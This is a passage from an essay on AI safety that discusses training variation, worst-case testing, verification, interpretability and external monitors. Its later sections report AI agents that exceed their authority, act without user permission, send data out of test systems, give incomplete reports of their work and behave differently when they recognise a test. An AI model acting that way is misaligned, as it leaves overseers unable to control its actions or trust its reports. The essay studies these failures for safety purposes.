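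However, a different opening step is not necessarily a different weakness, and Dash's grid is tiny. Stronger evidence would come from training many agents to the same average return and searching each one for its worst failures. Some results suggest that separately trained agents can share weaknesses, since other agents also failed in Ruderman and colleagues' mazes and lost to the ring attack. Retraining can therefore introduce a new flaw or reproduce the old one.

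### Testing the one agent that people will use

A sceptic can reply that variation between training runs does not matter for safety, because the developer releases only one set of weights. A patient being lifted by a robot is not affected by how another seed would have turned out. On this view, if half of all runs fail but the released agent passes a thorough test, the variation has only made training more expensive.

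Training several models and keeping the one that tests best works for any behaviour the test measures. A hospital that needs to classify pixelated images can train 50 models, test them all on such images and keep the best. A wide spread in their performance helps, because it makes the best model better. But the choice is close to random for behaviour the test leaves out. The test also has to be large to catch rare failures. If an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes on average, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Testing ten agents would take about 300,000 episodes, unless a search for failures finds them sooner.

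Most developers release more than one version of an agent, because they retrain when they have new data or want a new feature. If each new version independently has a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw that the tests miss, the chance that at least one of 12 versions has such a flaw is 46%. An old version's safety record is evidence about a new one only to the extent that training reproduces the same behaviour.

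An engineer can compare models from several training runs to find inputs on which they disagree, without knowing the right answers, and then test the released model more carefully on those inputs. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of ResNets gave different labels to about 25% of ordinary photographs of the kinds of object that also appear in ObjectNet, and to 51% of the ObjectNet images. Agreement is less informative because all the runs can share the same failure, such as walking agents that all fall on ice.

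### Discarding the runs that failed

Much of the instability in deep reinforcement learning is easy to see. A walker that never learned to stand scores near zero, and a language model that has collapsed writes nonsense or very short answers. No sensible developer would release either one. One could therefore argue that failed runs matter for the cost of training but not for safety.

Most of that is true for agents trained in a closed simulator. The experiments described so far give no evidence that an algorithm with many failed runs also produces more hidden flaws in its successful runs. The saturated walkers, for instance, failed in a way that any learning curve would reveal. The safety argument mainly concerns agents that score well, which a developer can't screen out by score.

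But an agent can do harm before anybody decides whether to release it. The agents AISI tested reached real people during an evaluation. AISI noticed because its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped all the attempts within about an hour of that alert. Discarding a bad agent doesn't undo what it did while it had access to the outside world. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in autumn 2026 and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A physical robot needs the same kind of protection while it learns.

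### How much can anyone demand?

The most practical objection to demanding good worst-case performance is that it is often impossible to guarantee. Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by their performance on the worst possible input, but Roughgarden points out in *Introduction*, a survey of alternatives to this approach, that strong guarantees of this kind are impossible for many fundamental problems. Judging an algorithm by its worst case can also mislead people into rejecting a very useful one. The simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, is fast on the problems that arise in practice but takes extremely long on some specially constructed ones.

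Protecting against the worst case can also make a system less useful. *Worst-Case Distributed Systems Design* gives the example of a bicycle helmet, which helps in some collisions but not against an eighteen-wheel lorry. Armour that could withstand the lorry would make it hard to cycle. Likewise, a robot that avoids dropping patients by never moving can't carry them.

When the simplex method runs slowly, it wastes time, but the user can stop it and try another method. Worst-case performance is the wrong standard there because the failures aren't serious. Where failures are serious, as with the hospital robot, the developer can still limit the worst-case requirement to a stated set of situations and to the failures that matter most. The robot may walk slowly, stop or ask for help, as long as it doesn't drop the patient. Minimax regret is another way to avoid penalising an agent for situations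 in which no policy could succeed.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that steering training towards better-behaved models need not lower ordinary test accuracy, since many models have nearly the same accuracy and some of them handle new conditions better. That applies only if such a model exists and the developer can find it. In Aryal and colleagues' slot-machine experiment, however, caution made the agent perform worse in safe worlds.

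For very capable systems, it also helps to distinguish failures of competence from failures of purpose. A walker that falls on ice lacks the skill to walk there, whereas the mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese was skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. It is probably impossible to eliminate every failure of competence, but preventing a system from ever working skilfully against its users is a narrower aim. The two kinds of failure can overlap, because a system that optimises hard for a slightly wrong estimate of what people want may turn a simple error into serious harm.

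Developers can try to improve worst-case behaviour by searching for failures and training on them, but each new failure may be harder to find than the last. If finding the Nth failure took 2ᴺ seconds, the 20th would take 12 days and the 40th about 35,000 years. Wide use exposes a system to far more situations than any search does, so it could trigger failures that the developer would never find.

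*Verification* avoids the search by proving that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. For example, an engineer might try to prove that no tilt reading within two degrees of the truth makes the walker exceed a torque limit. Such proofs become very hard for large networks. The engineer also has to define the forbidden output exactly, which is easy for a torque limit and much harder for deception.

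*Interpretability* research, which examines the computations inside a network, may be better suited to finding systems that skilfully pursue a wrong goal than to finding simple incompetence. Such a system relies on abilities it acquired in training, so the parts of the network that produce them should also be active on training data, where researchers can study them. This assumes that skills don't arise in some other way outside the training conditions. Repeatedly training away whatever the tools reveal is also risky, because the failures that remain may be the ones the tools can't detect.

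None of these methods offers a general guarantee for a large model, so developers also need safeguards outside the agent. A monitor that independently caught 99% of failures would miss only one of the 100 failures in a million uses. In AISI's most serious case, a human reviewer stopped the agent's attempt. AISI notes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert, so it would be unwise to count on the same protection against a more capable agent.

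### A release held back

OpenAI faced a trade-off between usefulness and reliability in September 2026. It had already used an earlier security incident to build a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that, without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. These self-reported figures suggest that a more capable model can also be better at staying within its limits.

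The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not continue that trend. It was better at completing demanding tasks without human help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled its planned October release. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, describes safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. Jain explains in fuller remarks that a model has to stay within its limits without giving up lazily at every obstacle.

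This release decision shows that a developer may hold back a more capable model because it behaves less dependably, but it is weak evidence about the other issues discussed here. The two versions almost certainly differed in more than their random numbers, and OpenAI has not said otherwise, so comparing them doesn't measure run-to-run variation. The published accounts also leave out how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped and how bad its worst actions were.

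OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's safety documentation, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate in the test will be lower than in real use, and running more episodes of the same test won't correct the underestimate.
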